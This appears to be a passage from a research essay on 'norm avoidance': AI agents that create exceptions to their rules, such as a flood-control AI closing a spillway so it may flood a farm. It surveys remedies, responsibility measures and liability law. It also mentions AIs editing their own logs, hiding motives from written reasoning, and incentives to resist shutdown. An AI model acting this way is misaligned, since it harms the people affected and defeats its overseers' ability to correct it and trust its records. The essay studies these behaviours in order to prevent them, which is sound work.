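*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of exploitation as norm avoidance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) illustrates it with another Pac-Man example. Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange ghost when he is next to it, to protect himself. Because eating ghosts also earns points, he has a reason to walk up to an orange ghost and then eat it in "self-defence".

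People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people apparently adopted dogs partly so that they could go outside to walk them. Alcaraz thinks it would be unfair to forbid this, because people have a right to adopt dogs and nobody can easily check their reasons. He thinks artificial agents have no such rights, so designers can hold them to a higher standard.

To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz distinguishes breaking a norm from failing to do what it asks. An exception "defeats" a norm when it stops the norm from applying. Let C be −1 if the agent does what the norm would normally forbid, and 0 otherwise. Let D be −1 if an exception has defeated the norm, and 0 otherwise. A violation is then:

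V = min(0, C − D)

If the AI floods the farm when no exception applies, C is −1 and D is 0, so V is −1. If it floods the farm after an exception has defeated the norm, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. An agent that tries only to avoid violations therefore treats creating an exception as equal to obeying the norm.

Alcaraz's test of responsibility asks whether the agent could have done something that made the defeat of the norm less likely. Write Q(a) for the expected value of D if the agent does a. The agent is responsible if some other available act x satisfies:

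Q(x) > Q(a)

Suppose the AI must not flood the farm unless it has no better way to save the town. If the storm is certain, closing the spillway has a value of −1 and keeping it open has a value of 0, so an AI that closes it is responsible. If the storm is 30% likely, closing it has a value of −0.3, and the AI is still responsible. If a landslide has already blocked the spillway, both acts have a value of −1, and the AI is not responsible.

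Like Naumov and Yew's definition of blame, this test doesn't depend on what the agent wanted. It also sets no minimum increase in probability, so even an act that raises the chance of an exception by one in a million counts.

Alcaraz gives two conditions that excuse an agent. The first is that an outside cause defeated the norm and the agent has no compliant route to its goal. The second is that the agent defeated the norm while pursuing a goal by a compliant route, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in place. His formal definition counts an act as norm avoidance if "at least one" of these conditions fails. Read literally, this is too strict, because it excuses only agents that meet both. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road meets the first condition but not the second, since it didn't defeat the norm in pursuit of another goal. Alcaraz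 nevertheless treats its behaviour as correct. It makes more sense to read the definition as excusing an agent that meets either condition.

### Six test cases and three remedies

Alcaraz tests his remedies on six small decision problems.

| Case | Situation | Behaviour Alcaraz considers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car may drive on the pavement if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no other route. | Drive on the pavement |
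| 2 | The road is blocked, but there is a longer legal route. | Take the longer route |
| 3 | An agent may buy power from the national grid only if it has taken less than the ideal amount from a shared pool. It could take less on purpose. | Take the ideal amount and buy nothing |
| 4 | The agent takes less because it is sharing power with its neighbours. | Share the power, then buy more |
| 5 | A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for extra passengers and then speed. | Leave on time |
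| 6 | The tram has a separate goal of serving a crowded stop, and could make up the time by stopping more briefly later. | Wait, then keep to the speed limit |

An agent that simply maximises reward gets only case 1 right. Of its mistakes, only the one in case 5 comes from creating an exception and then using it. In cases 3, 4 and 6 it breaks the norm openly, since it has no reason to avoid violations, and in case 2 the exception comes from outside. The agents most likely to create exceptions are those that put avoiding violations first and reward second. Alcaraz's comparison doesn't include an agent with just those two priorities.

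His three remedies all rank an agent's aims strictly, using each aim only to break ties in the ones above it.

- The basic ranking puts avoiding violations first, then avoiding the use of exceptions the agent created, then reward. It gets four cases right and fails cases 2 and 4.
- The compliant ranking adds reaching goals and avoiding the use of any exception, and puts both above reward. This makes the car in case 2 take the longer route, so it gets five cases right.
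- The opportunist ranking also excuses an agent that created an exception while efficiently pursuing another of its goals. It gets all six right.

The perfect score depends partly on one's view of case 4. Alcaraz thinks an agent that has shared power with its neighbours is allowed to use the exception this creates, but he suggests the compliant ranking for anyone who disagrees. One reason to disagree is that an agent with several goals could choose whichever one opened an exception it could benefit from. If maintenance were one of the flood-control AI's goals, it could do the maintenance just before a storm for the sake of the 10 units.

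The basic ranking handles the original flood example well. Suppose one norm forbids flooding the farm unless there is no better way to save the town, and another forbids letting the town flood. On day 1 the AI can avoid violations whether or not it closes the spillway, but closing it would lead the AI to use an exception it had created, so it keeps the spillway in service. If it has closed the spillway anyway, it diverts the water on day 2, because letting the town flood would be a violation and diverting the water would not. The remembered charge prevents the manufactured dilemma without letting four more people die.

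This works only because a separate norm protects the town. If the only norm protected the farm, the AI would avoid using the exception it had created and let five people drown. The ranking also does worse than a whole-plan rule when the storm is 30% likely. An AI using the ranking would refuse to close the spillway, even though the maintenance would save more lives than would be lost by closing it, unless another norm required the maintenance.

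All six cases are tiny, and the result of each act is certain. Alcaraz notes that the right behaviour might be different under uncertainty, because an agent could refuse to take even a small chance of ending up in a bad position. His remedies also don't cover agents that cooperate by creating exceptions for each other, as two AIs might if one controlled the spillway and the other the gates to the farm.

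### How harm disappears into the baseline

The same problem arises in research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing its job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) discusses agents that are penalized according to how far the world differs from a baseline. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

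Designers can calculate the baseline from the start of the task, or update it at every step by asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Updating it can let harm go unpenalized. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later and breaks. The agent gets no penalty when it puts the vase down, because the vase is still intact. It also gets none when the vase breaks, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

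The AI that closes its spillway benefits in the same way. Nobody dies on day 1. On day 2, five people will die if the AI does nothing, and one will die if it diverts the water. Compared with the updated baseline, the AI hasn't killed anybody and has saved four lives. If its designers rewarded it for improving on that baseline, it would have a reason to create emergencies and then reduce the damage.

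One solution is to predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. Krakovna and colleagues call these predictions "inaction rollouts". After the agent puts the vase on the belt, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, whereas it would have stayed intact if the agent had left it alone. The agent can therefore be penalized for the damage when it puts the vase down.

This doesn't work as well for the spillway, because the AI has to open it when the storm comes. Both predictions assume the AI does nothing from now on, so five people die in each, whether the spillway is in service or closed. Closing the spillway removes a way to stop a harmful process, whereas putting a vase on a moving belt starts one.

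A better measure would count lost options. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach possible states of the world. If R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, and there are N possible states, the penalty for being in s instead of the baseline state b is:

(1/N) × the sum over all x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

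If we count only deaths, the storm can end in three ways, with zero, one or five people dead. The AI can reach all three outcomes with the spillway in service but only two with it closed, so closing it has a penalty of 1/3. If the designers multiply the penalty by 31, it becomes about 10.3 units, which is more than the AI would gain from flooding the farm.

But opening the spillway on day 2 also has a penalty of 1/3, because the AI can then no longer reach the outcome in which it does nothing and five people die. The measure treats the loss of a terrible outcome like the loss of a good one. Unless saving the town earned it more than 10.3 units, the AI would do best by letting the town flood. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that measures like this still need some account of which effects are good and which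 are bad.

### Remembering a closed option

The timing of the penalty also matters. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With an updated baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

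Similarly, an AI that had already received the full penalty for closing the spillway would have no reason to reopen it before the storm. Krakovna and colleagues recommend calculating the baseline from the start of the task. In that baseline, the door is shut and the vase is safe, so the agent has a reason to shut the door. Likewise, the AI would continue to be penalized for the closed spillway until it reopened it.

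They build this into a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent imagines a task it might receive later and compares itself with another agent that has followed the baseline from the start. It loses reward if it has made itself less able to do a task the other agent could still do. For example, the task might be to get everyone safely through a storm, which an AI could still do if it had left the spillway alone but not if it had closed it.

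But a baseline from the start can encourage an agent to undo its own good work. In another example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to restore that outcome. An AI rewarded for saving a town from a flood might let the town flood afterwards for the same reason.

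Lindner and colleagues find that no existing baseline encourages an agent to shut the door without also encouraging it to put the vase back. One suggestion is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, but they point out that this would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

### Charging for justified harm

The designers can remove the incentive in the flood example more simply by penalizing the AI every time it floods the farm, even when flooding it is the right thing to do. Suppose the penalty is 20 for flooding the farm and 50 for letting the town flood. Keeping the spillway and opening it is then worth 0. Closing the spillway and diverting the water is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and closing it and doing nothing is worth −50. The AI therefore keeps the spillway on day 1. If the spillway is closed on day 2, the AI diverts the water, since −10 is better than −50.

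A penalty in training is a way to shape behaviour and need not express blame. Penalizing an AI for a justified act is therefore different from punishing a parent who speeds to the hospital, which would be unfair. If a landslide has blocked the spillway, the penalty doesn't change what the AI does, because the alternative carries a larger one.

Penalties of this sort already work in larger games. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) train agents that add up penalties over a whole game. Each norm has a small program that tracks past events, so a penalty can depend on what the agent did earlier. Designers could use this to penalize an AI more for flooding a farm after closing the spillway itself than for flooding it after a landslide.

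Ordinary agents in the Pac-Man maze ate more than 3.6 ghosts per game, while agents trained with the vegan norm by either of two learning methods ate fewer than 0.01. Scores also fell, from about 1,490 points to between 839 and 869, partly because eating ghosts earns points.

The researchers also gave the agent a more important norm requiring it to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, so it had to break one norm or the other. With the better learning method, the agent ate 1.03 ghosts per game and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games, so it mostly did only the harm that the conflict required. But the designers had built the conflict into the game, so this doesn't show whether an agent would create a conflict for its own benefit.

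Choosing the penalties is difficult. If designers rank aims strictly, with no trade-offs, the agent may do nothing useful. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Because any journey carries some risk of a collision, the car never leaves the garage. Neufeld and colleagues instead look for penalties that let the agent accept a slightly worse result on an important norm for a much better result on a less important one.

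*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a nearly strict ranking of norms affects a trolley case. An agent can let a trolley kill five people, switch it towards three, or push one person into its path. If avoiding personal violence comes first, it has a weight of 200 and reducing deaths has a weight of 1. Pushing then scores 0.004 out of 1, and letting five people die scores 0.995. Switching scores 0.997, so saving two lives adds just 0.002.

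*MoralityGym* scores an agent's behaviour over whole episodes in 98 trolley-style problems, but in this example the trolley is already on its way. A test of whether an agent manufactures dilemmas would have to begin earlier, while the agent could still keep everyone safe, and offer it some benefit for giving up that chance.

### Absolute prohibitions and refusal

Designers could also remove the exception. If the AI may never send water onto an occupied farm, closing the spillway can't give it permission to do so. It also helps if the AI is always allowed to refuse, whatever the consequences. Alice, who blew up a dam, tried to justify flooding a farm by making inaction disastrous. An AI that is always allowed to refuse gets no new permission by making refusal harmful, and nobody else can get it to flood the farm by threatening to drown the town.

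Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats a short list of acts in this way, including helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints limit what Claude itself may do, but don't require it to stop others from doing the same things. Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing, so they can't conflict with each other. The constitution acknowledges that refusing can go against Claude's other values.

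The cost of such a prohibition depends on how often an innocent agent would need the exception. Suppose a fraction q of storms arrive when a landslide or some other accident has blocked the spillway, and an AI with permission to divert would deliberately close the spillway before a further fraction r. With the permission, one person dies each time, so the expected number of deaths per storm is q + r. With the prohibition, the AI has no reason to close the spillway deliberately, but five people die after each accident, so the expected number is 5q. The prohibition saves lives only if:

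r > 4q

If accidents block the spillway before 1% of storms, the AI would have to manufacture a dilemma before more than 4% of storms to make the prohibition worthwhile. An absolute rule makes more sense for weapons of mass destruction, because an AI will hardly ever need to help build one to save lives. A flood-control system will sometimes face real emergencies in which every option is harmful.

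Refusal also has to be reasonably safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving a car on a motorway can't just stop acting. Even a baseline from the start of the task doesn't help if the AI took over from a human driver while the car was moving. The designers of the flood-control system could make refusal safer by fitting a spillway gate that opens automatically when the water rises, or by having an engineer ready to take over. They could also require the engineer's approval before the AI closes the spillway, so that it can't remove the safe option on its own.

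## Whether an AI should answer for the dilemmas it engineers

If an AI closes its spillway to get an excuse for flooding the farm, and the flood kills someone, the victim's family will want somebody to answer for it. Holding the AI responsible could mean three things. Investigators could attribute the death to the AI's choice rather than to the storm or a faulty gate. People could blame the AI, which means judging that it did wrong and condemning it for that. Or a court could make someone pay damages.

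People are often responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. By their definition, the uncle was responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on. The lorry driver wasn't responsible, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever he did. Yet the uncle was trying to obey the law, and few people would blame him. Someone who is neither responsible nor to blame can still have to pay, as employers often do for harm their employees caused.

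### The argument for attribution

The case for attributing the drowning to the AI has four premises:

1. Causation: the AI's closure of the spillway removed the benign option.
2. Control: the AI could have kept the spillway in service.
3. Foresight: it knew, or should have known, that somebody would probably die as a result.
4. Purpose: it closed the spillway in order to make flooding the farm the least wrong act left.

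Causation is harder to establish if something else would have removed the option anyway. Suppose an engineer would have closed the spillway an hour later if the AI hadn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a definition of causation that handles such cases. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. To test whether Suzy caused the damage, they hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw and ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown either. The bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw was a cause. By the same test, the AI caused the loss of the spillway.

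The AI seems to have had enough control for investigators to attribute the outcome to it, even if blame requires a deeper kind of freedom. In the formal literature, an agent could have done otherwise if it had a strategy, meaning a plan of action, that would have prevented the outcome. The AI had one, since it could have kept the spillway in service and opened it when the storm came. Someone could object that a program that always picks the highest-scoring act has no control, because it could only have done what it did. But people's choices may also have sufficient causes, and nobody concludes that investigators can't attribute anything to people.

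Foresight matters because an agent can have a way to prevent harm without knowing what it is. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of drawing straws. Bob could have avoided the short straw by picking the other one, but he had no way to know which was which, so it would be strange to hold him responsible. They also discuss an agent that knowingly does something that will leave it temporarily unsure how to get a good result. They think its ignorance is no excuse, because it knows beforehand that the confusion will pass and that it will get another chance. An AI that deletes its record of the spillway on day 1 is in an even worse position. It knew about the safe option when it deleted the record, even though it may not know on day 2 that the option ever existed.

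An AI also can't escape responsibility by avoiding information. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings sent to him. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had rather than those he had. An AI that could easily have read the storm forecast should be judged the same way.

The death would be attributable to the AI even without the premise about purpose, which Alcaraz's test of responsibility also omits. Purpose makes the dilemma a manufactured one, and it matters much more for blame than for attribution.

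### Which choice carries the responsibility

An investigator who looks only at day 2 could wrongly clear the AI, because with the spillway closed and the storm overhead, it has no strategy for preventing a death. Most formal accounts avoid this mistake by using a game tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and ends in the possible outcomes. In Mohsen and Naumov (2026), *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if it had a strategy to avoid harm at any point on the path that led there. The AI had such a strategy on day 1, so it is responsible.

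The result depends on how one describes the harm. If the harm is "the person on the farm dies", the AI could still have prevented it on day 2 by letting the town flood. An AI whose spillway had been blocked by a landslide could have done the same, so the test would make that innocent AI responsible too. Mohsen and Naumov face a similar problem with factories that must each dump a pollutant into one of two lakes. A factory can always save the fish in one lake by endangering those in another, so they count the death of fish in any lake as the harm. If any death counts as the harm in the flood example, the test makes the AI that closed its own spillway responsible, but not the AI whose spillway was blocked by the landslide.

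They also describe responsibility for "seeing to" harm, which falls on the agent that removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome. If the storm is certain, the AI becomes responsible in this sense when it closes the spillway. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, explains why removing the last possibility of a bad outcome isn't enough to earn praise for a good one. A doctor leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and cures him on the seventh. The cure removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor deserves no praise for the patient's survival, because the patient might have died at any time before it. Similarly, if diverting the water might have failed, an AI that closed its spillway can't take credit for saving the five people in the town.

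Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, measure responsibility in units of probability and add it up over all of an agent's past choices. Their simplest measure starts from γ(v), the lowest probability of harm that is still possible at point v if the agent and everyone else act for the best and every unknown turns out well. An agent's responsibility for a choice is the increase it causes:

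responsibility for the choice = γ(after the choice) − γ(before the choice)

If the harm is "somebody dies" and the storm is certain, γ is 0 before the AI closes the spillway, because it can still save everyone, and 1 afterwards. Closing the spillway therefore adds 1, and diverting the water on day 2 adds 1 − 1 = 0. If the storm is 30% likely, closing the spillway adds 0.3.

The measure fails when a storm is possible but nobody can give its probability. It uses the best case, in which no storm comes, so γ is still 0 after the closure. If the storm arrives, γ rises to 1, but that increase is attributed to the weather. The AI's total is therefore 0, although it gave up the only safe option. Heitzig and Hiller's second measure fixes this by using the worst case instead. But if an engineer might have closed the spillway anyway, the worst case was already a death, and the AI again has no responsibility.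 Their other two measures treat each scenario separately and take the largest difference the agent's choice could have made. One counts the whole risk the agent took, and the other counts only the excess over the least risky choice available.

| Situation when the AI closes the spillway | Best case | Worst case | Risk taken | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storm is certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
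| The storm is 30% likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A storm may come, but nobody knows the odds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The storm is certain, but an engineer might have closed the spillway anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, all of the responsibility comes from the closure and none from diverting the water. The last two measures differ when every choice is risky. Suppose either a storm is coming or the spillway gate is about to burst, and the AI can't tell which. Closing the gate is fatal if the storm is coming, and leaving it in service is fatal if it is about to burst. Counting the whole risk makes the AI fully responsible whatever it does, while counting the excess gives it no responsibility either way. The excess measure seems fairer to an AI with a cracked gate, and it still holds an AI responsible for closing a sound one. Heitzig and Hiller don't think any of their measures is clearly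 the best.

These measures add up past choices, so a bad choice still counts even if luck averts the harm or the harm comes much later. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* argues that someone who hesitates to save a drowning stranger, then happens to get a second chance and takes it, still bears some responsibility for having risked the stranger's life. An AI that closes its spillway would likewise bear some responsibility, even if a change in the weather then averted the harm. The paper also argues that a bomber is no less responsible for a bomb with a 50-year timer than for one that explodes at once. By the same reasoning, closing a spillway months before the storm season wouldn't excuse the AI.

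### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate a degree of blameworthiness by comparing what the agent did with each alternative. Let δ be how much more likely the harm was than it would have been under the alternative. Let c be the cost to the agent of what it did and c′ the cost of the alternative. Then:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c′ − c, 0)) / N

N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall score is the highest score that any alternative gives.

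If the storm is 30% likely, keeping the spillway in service would have reduced the chance of a death from 0.3 to 0, so δ is 0.3. Suppose that keeping it in service costs 2 units more than closing it, and that N is 20. The AI's blameworthiness is then 0.3 × 18/20 = 0.27. Whoever applies the formula has to decide which costs count. The 10 units the AI would forgo by sparing the farm shouldn't count, because the AI's own motive would then reduce its blame.

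If the engineer was certain to close the spillway anyway, the formula gives the AI a blameworthiness of 0, even though it intentionally caused the closure, because its choice made no difference to the chance of a death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result in a similar case, but add that people can rarely be certain what someone else would have done. Heitzig and Hiller don't allow an agent to rely on the likelihood of other people's choices. That seems better here, because otherwise two AIs that each knew the other would close the spillway could both be blameless.

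### Showing what the closure was for

The simplest test of purpose is whether the AI would have closed the spillway if flooding the farm had stayed forbidden afterwards. If not, it closed the spillway to get permission to flood the farm.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention works in a similar way. An agent intends to affect an outcome if, were that outcome fixed at the value its act would give it, some other act would be at least as good for the agent. Say the storm is certain and closing the spillway costs the AI 1 unit. Closing is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and keeping the spillway in service is worth 0. If the farm were going to flood whatever the AI did on day 1, keeping the spillway would be worth 10, which is better than 9. So the AI intended to flood the farm. If only the death were fixed, keeping the spillway would still be worth 0, so the AI didn't intend the death. (If the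 person who builds the model can't separate the flood from the drowning, the AI intended both. The authors acknowledge that their results depend on such choices.)

An AI with two motives can pass the simple test. Suppose closing the spillway saves 1 unit instead of costing 1. The AI would then have closed it even if flooding the farm had stayed forbidden, so the test suggests that it had no interest in the permission. To handle such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if held fixed, would remove the agent's reason to act. If only the flood is held fixed, closing the spillway is worth 11 and keeping it open is worth 10, so the AI still has a reason to close it. If the saving is held fixed too, the two options are worth the same, so the AI intended both outcomes. This method gives the right answer, but it requires already knowing what the AI values.

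In practice, investigators have three main kinds of evidence.

Logs can show when the gate closed, whether the AI had read the forecast, and what else it could have done. They can sometimes rule out purpose, because an AI with no access to any forecast couldn't have timed the closure to a storm. If a system scores plans explicitly, its logs might even show that the highest-scoring plan included flooding the farm. A large neural network's logs may have no such entry, and an AI that controls its own logs could leave things out.

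Engineers can also run the AI many times in a simulated storm and change one thing at a time. They could forbid flooding the farm even after a closure, or allow it but remove the 10-unit gain. If closures become rarer in both cases, the AI was probably closing the spillway for the gain. If they become rarer only when flooding is forbidden, it may be closing the spillway in order to flood the farm, for a reason nobody has identified.

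Suppose the AI closes the spillway in 90% of ordinary runs and 30% of runs without the gain. If the gain never makes it less likely to close the spillway, then (90 − 30)/90, or two-thirds, of the ordinary closures depended on the gain. That could satisfy a civil court that asks what is more likely than not, but it can't show whether the closure on the night of the storm was one of them. A small number of runs also proves little, since an AI that never closes the spillway in 20 runs could still have a true closure rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The AI may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation or if its developers have updated it since the accident.

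Reasoning that the AI wrote down before acting is useful evidence of its motive. A note that closing the spillway will make it acceptable to flood the farm is strong evidence, especially if the AI no longer closes the spillway when engineers remove that thought and rerun it. A harmless-looking note is much weaker evidence, because written reasoning may leave out what drove the choice, and an AI trained not to mention a motive may still have it. Explanations the AI gives investigators afterwards are weaker still.

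Shi warns against judging agents by their plans alone. People can sometimes read the strategy of a pre-programmed agent, but holding it responsible for a plan it never carried out would be punishing "thoughtcrime". People can still use a plan to explain an act the AI did perform, such as closing a gate. Developers who find a plan to engineer dilemmas should fix the AI before it acts, but they can do that without holding it responsible.

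### When several agents share the controls

Dividing the controls between agents can leave nobody responsible. In the earlier case, a maintenance AI closes the spillway and a separate gate AI floods the farm. The maintenance AI never had a strategy that guaranteed everyone's safety, because the gate AI might have failed to open a working spillway. The gate AI never had one either, because it couldn't prevent the closure. So neither is responsible on Mohsen and Naumov's main definition, although the maintenance AI saw to the harm.

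*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to fill the gap. If a conference never assigns a reviewer to a paper, no reviewer is to blame for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for there being no one to blame, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. The maintenance AI has second-order responsibility because it could have kept the spillway in service, which would have guaranteed that the gate AI was responsible for any death. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at the nth order or below.

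Someone who could have made a decision remains responsible for it after delegating it. In Naumov and Tao's example, a dean can make an unpopular decision or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member can settle the vote alone, so none is individually responsible for the result, but the dean always is. Similarly, operators who could have decided about the spillway themselves remain responsible after handing the decision to a group of AIs.

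Mohsen and Naumov also ask when a system can guarantee that at least k agents are responsible for any harm. Their answer depends roughly on how many wrong choices it takes to make the harm unavoidable. With one spillway, a single wrong choice is enough, so no division of the controls could make two agents responsible for every drowning. Requiring an engineer to approve closures wouldn't change this, because a single failure to open a working spillway would still flood the town. The town would need a second safe option, such as another spillway under separate control that could carry all the water, with the farm gates locked unless both spillways were out of service.

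### The case against blaming an AI

Blame seems to require moral agency, the capacity to understand that an act is wrong and to act on that understanding. People don't blame a dog or a toddler the way they blame an adult. Naumov and Tao note that "responsibility gap" often refers to harm done by an agent that lacks this capacity, and that many writers count AI systems among such agents.

One reply is that the capacity comes in degrees. An AI that could recognise a contrived excuse in unfamiliar cases, explain what is wrong with it, and change its behaviour in response would have at least part of what blame requires. But engineering a dilemma, which would show a person to be cunning and cynical, is poor evidence that an AI is a moral agent. The AI with the two-part decision rule closes its spillway because doing so maximises a number within a constraint, and it can do this without understanding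 why drowning someone is bad.

Another objection is that nobody can punish an AI. It may have no money or freedom to lose, and if it is fined, its owner pays. Yet operators can retrain it, restrict what it controls or replace it, and to justify this they need only attribute the dilemma to the AI. If an AI had interests, punishing it might be possible, but the punishment would also have to be fair. An AI usually has no say in its decision rule, so it would have an excuse that people who made themselves selfish lack.

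The most practical objection to blaming AIs is that a company whose AI drowned somebody could escape blame by pointing to the AI. This would follow only if responsibility were a fixed quantity, so that more for the AI meant less for the company. Heitzig and Hiller reject that idea. If two people shoot a third, each can be more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would be. In a second case, suppose developers choose a step-by-step rule that leads the AI to close the spillway, where a whole-plan rule would have led it to keep the spillway open. If a storm is 30% likely, their choice raises the chance of a death by 0.3, as does the AI's closure, and neither figure reduces the other.

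It therefore makes sense to attribute the drowning to the AI's choice, so that people look for the cause in the right place, and to blame the humans who gave it that choice. Jiang and Naumov likewise suggest in their paper on gaps and diffusion that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. People may have better reasons to blame more capable AIs, but the makers of those AIs would be no less responsible.

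### What developers and operators owe

The developers who chose the step-by-step rule may never have thought about closures, but they were still negligent if careful developers would have found the problem. Researchers have published enough about norm avoidance that ignorance is becoming a weak excuse, at least for a system that controls a river.

Developers have a duty to the public to test such a system for this behaviour before they sell it, and the tests should begin before the emergency does. They should also tell buyers which options the AI can remove and how far into the future it counts deaths.

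Operators have different duties because they control the setting. They know when storms usually come, and they may have given the AI an incentive to flood the farm, for example by rewarding it for filling a reservoir there. They should keep a record of closures that the AI can't edit, and investigate any pattern of closures before storms. If somebody dies, the operators and developers owe the family compensation, and they also owe it to everybody downstream to change the AI's decision rule.

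Penalizing the AI for its share of responsibility can give the AI itself a reason to be careful. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their gains, such as a shorter journey, against penalties for being responsible for a crash. In the flood example, a 30% chance of a storm makes closing the spillway worth 3 units to the AI and gives it 0.3 units of responsibility. A penalty of more than 10 per unit of responsibility would deter it. But if its designers used the best-case measure and gave the AI no probability for the storm, the total penalty would be 0 however high the rate per unit was.

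### Product liability in the European Union

The law mostly deals with which person or company should pay, rather than what an AI deserves. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 rules on defective products. The new definition of "product" includes software, according to the European Parliament's summary. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) adds that the directive covers AI, requires companies to disclose evidence, allows courts to presume a defect in some cases, and extends liability to updates.

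The directive entered into force in December 2024, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so products first sold on 9 December are now covered. Some later summaries still give the old date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A flood controller installed in the summer of 2026 could therefore come under the directive if its developer gave it a substantially different decision rule in 2027.

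Under these rules, a claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A controller that shuts its only safe outlet before storms would seem to fail that test easily. The defect lies in closing the outlet, even if the AI chose the lesser evil on day 2, as the maker might argue. Robinson and Alexander would also look to the closure for the fault of a person who did the same thing.

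The claimant wouldn't have to prove that the AI closed the spillway on purpose either, though doing so would help show that the closure came from the design rather than a chance malfunction.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill that introduced this rule became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026.

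The ban doesn't make anybody liable, so the family would still need grounds for a claim, such as the general duty of ordinary care that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also raise the comparative fault of other people.

The developer of the flood controller couldn't avoid liability by saying that the AI decided on its own to close the spillway. The developer could argue instead that nobody could have foreseen such a decision, or that the operator had ignored a warning. The outcome might then depend on whether a careful developer would have tested for closures before storms. If the developer had seen the AI close the spillway in simulation, it would be very hard to argue that the real closure was unforeseeable.

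### Legal duties for AI agents

Some people want the law to address AIs directly. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The EU's new directive instead puts liability on businesses. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed "law-following AI", under which the law would impose duties on AI agents without treating them as persons. Developers would have to design agents that obey those duties even against their users' wishes.

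Duties of this kind could prevent harm that compensation only makes up for afterwards. They would also help when an AI's user wants the farm flooded, since the AI would have to refuse. But if the law excuses harmful acts done from necessity, an AI that tries only to avoid breaking the law has an incentive to create the necessity first, like Pac-Man walking up to a ghost in order to eat it in self-defence. The Model Penal Code, read literally, would allow this. Lawmakers who want AIs to have legal duties would therefore need to add something like Hruschka's secondary duty not to create the need for the harmful act.
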